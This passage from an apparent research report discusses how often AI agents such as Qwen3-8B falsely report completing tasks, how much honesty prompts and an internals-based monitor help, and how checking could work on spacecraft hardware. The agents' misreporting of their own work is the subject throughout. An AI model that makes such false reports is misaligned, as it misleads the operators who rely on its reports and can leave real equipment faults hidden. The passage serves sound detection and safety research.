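| Gemma3-12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | Report failures honestly | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up easily | 80.9% | 19.7% |
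| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Report failures honestly | 33.1% | 9.8% |

Asking Qwen3-8B to be honest reduced its rate from 73.6 to 33.1 percent. This takes almost no effort and needs no access to the model's internals, so operators should probably do it whether or not they use a monitor.

The percentages don't show how often agents make false reports in ordinary use, because the researchers built in the failures. They also excluded runs that ended without a usable report. The monitor needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell online access to a model don't usually provide. Engineers also have to train the monitor separately for each model. Results on small models may not hold for much larger ones.

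For an operator, the main limitation is that a more honest report doesn't complete the task. The agent may now admit that it couldn't close the valve, but the valve is still open. The monitor may also miss honest mistakes caused by faults outside the model. If a stuck switch reads "closed", the agent's report will match all the data it received, and its internal activity may look normal.

### Do these results apply to physical equipment?

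None of these studies involved physical equipment, and Chen and colleagues say they haven't established whether their results apply to real robots. The AI-planned Perseverance drives used a real rover but didn't test the AI's reports. Checking may be harder on hardware in some ways and easier in others.

Confirming a physical state is harder than checking a file because a checker can read a file exactly but can only measure a physical state through sensors. The StateAct checker counted 8 events in the calendar itself, whereas a spacecraft's database entry for a valve is only a report about the valve. A checker could correctly read "closed" from that entry while the valve leaked, as the helium valve on the Peregrine lander did.

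The wording of the task therefore matters more on hardware. If the instruction is "close the valve", a checker might look only at the valve's status. It would have to look at the pressure if the instruction were "stop helium from entering the oxidizer tank, and confirm that the tank pressure is steady for 10 minutes". That instruction includes an effect check, so the checker doesn't have to devise one.

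Physical states can also change after a check. A closed valve can start leaking an hour later, whereas a saved spreadsheet normally stays the same until someone edits it. One check may therefore not be enough, and the checker needs the same time windows for its readings as a human controller does.

Retrying is riskier too. The StateAct checker could send the agent back three times, and Luo and colleagues could replay an agent's commands on a fresh computer, but operators can't replay an engine burn or fire the same explosive bolt twice. For such steps, the checker has to examine the command before the agent sends it. This catches a wrong command but can't confirm the command's effect.

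Physical equipment, though, offers evidence that office work often lacks. The StateAct checker struggled to check values because it had only the documents that the main agent had already misread. A heater that draws 2 amperes produces a current reading and a rise in temperature, regardless of how a model interpreted the instruction. An AI checker might still look at the wrong heater's current, but a simple program can compare the right reading with its expected value without relying on a model's interpretation.

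The rate of false reports could also be higher or lower on real robots than in the simulated homes. Glare, dust and shadow could make it harder to tell from a real camera's images whether something is open or closed. But real robots usually have force and position sensors, while the agents in the simulated homes had only pictures.

Operators could measure the rate of false reports for their own equipment by planting faults on a ground test stand. For example, engineers could disconnect a heater without telling the agent, ask it to warm a battery, and count how often it reports success. Instruments that the agent can't read would show the battery's real temperature. If the agent made no false reports in 60 such trials, the engineers could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate above about 5 percent for that kind of fault. They would need separate trials for stuck switches, stale readings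 and leaking valves.

Counting the false reports that supervisors notice in normal operation is a poor way to measure how accurate agents' reports are. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about the ways agents fail at delegated work, including misrepresenting what they did. The users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of what people miss, but they suggest that such a count would leave out some of the most serious false reports.
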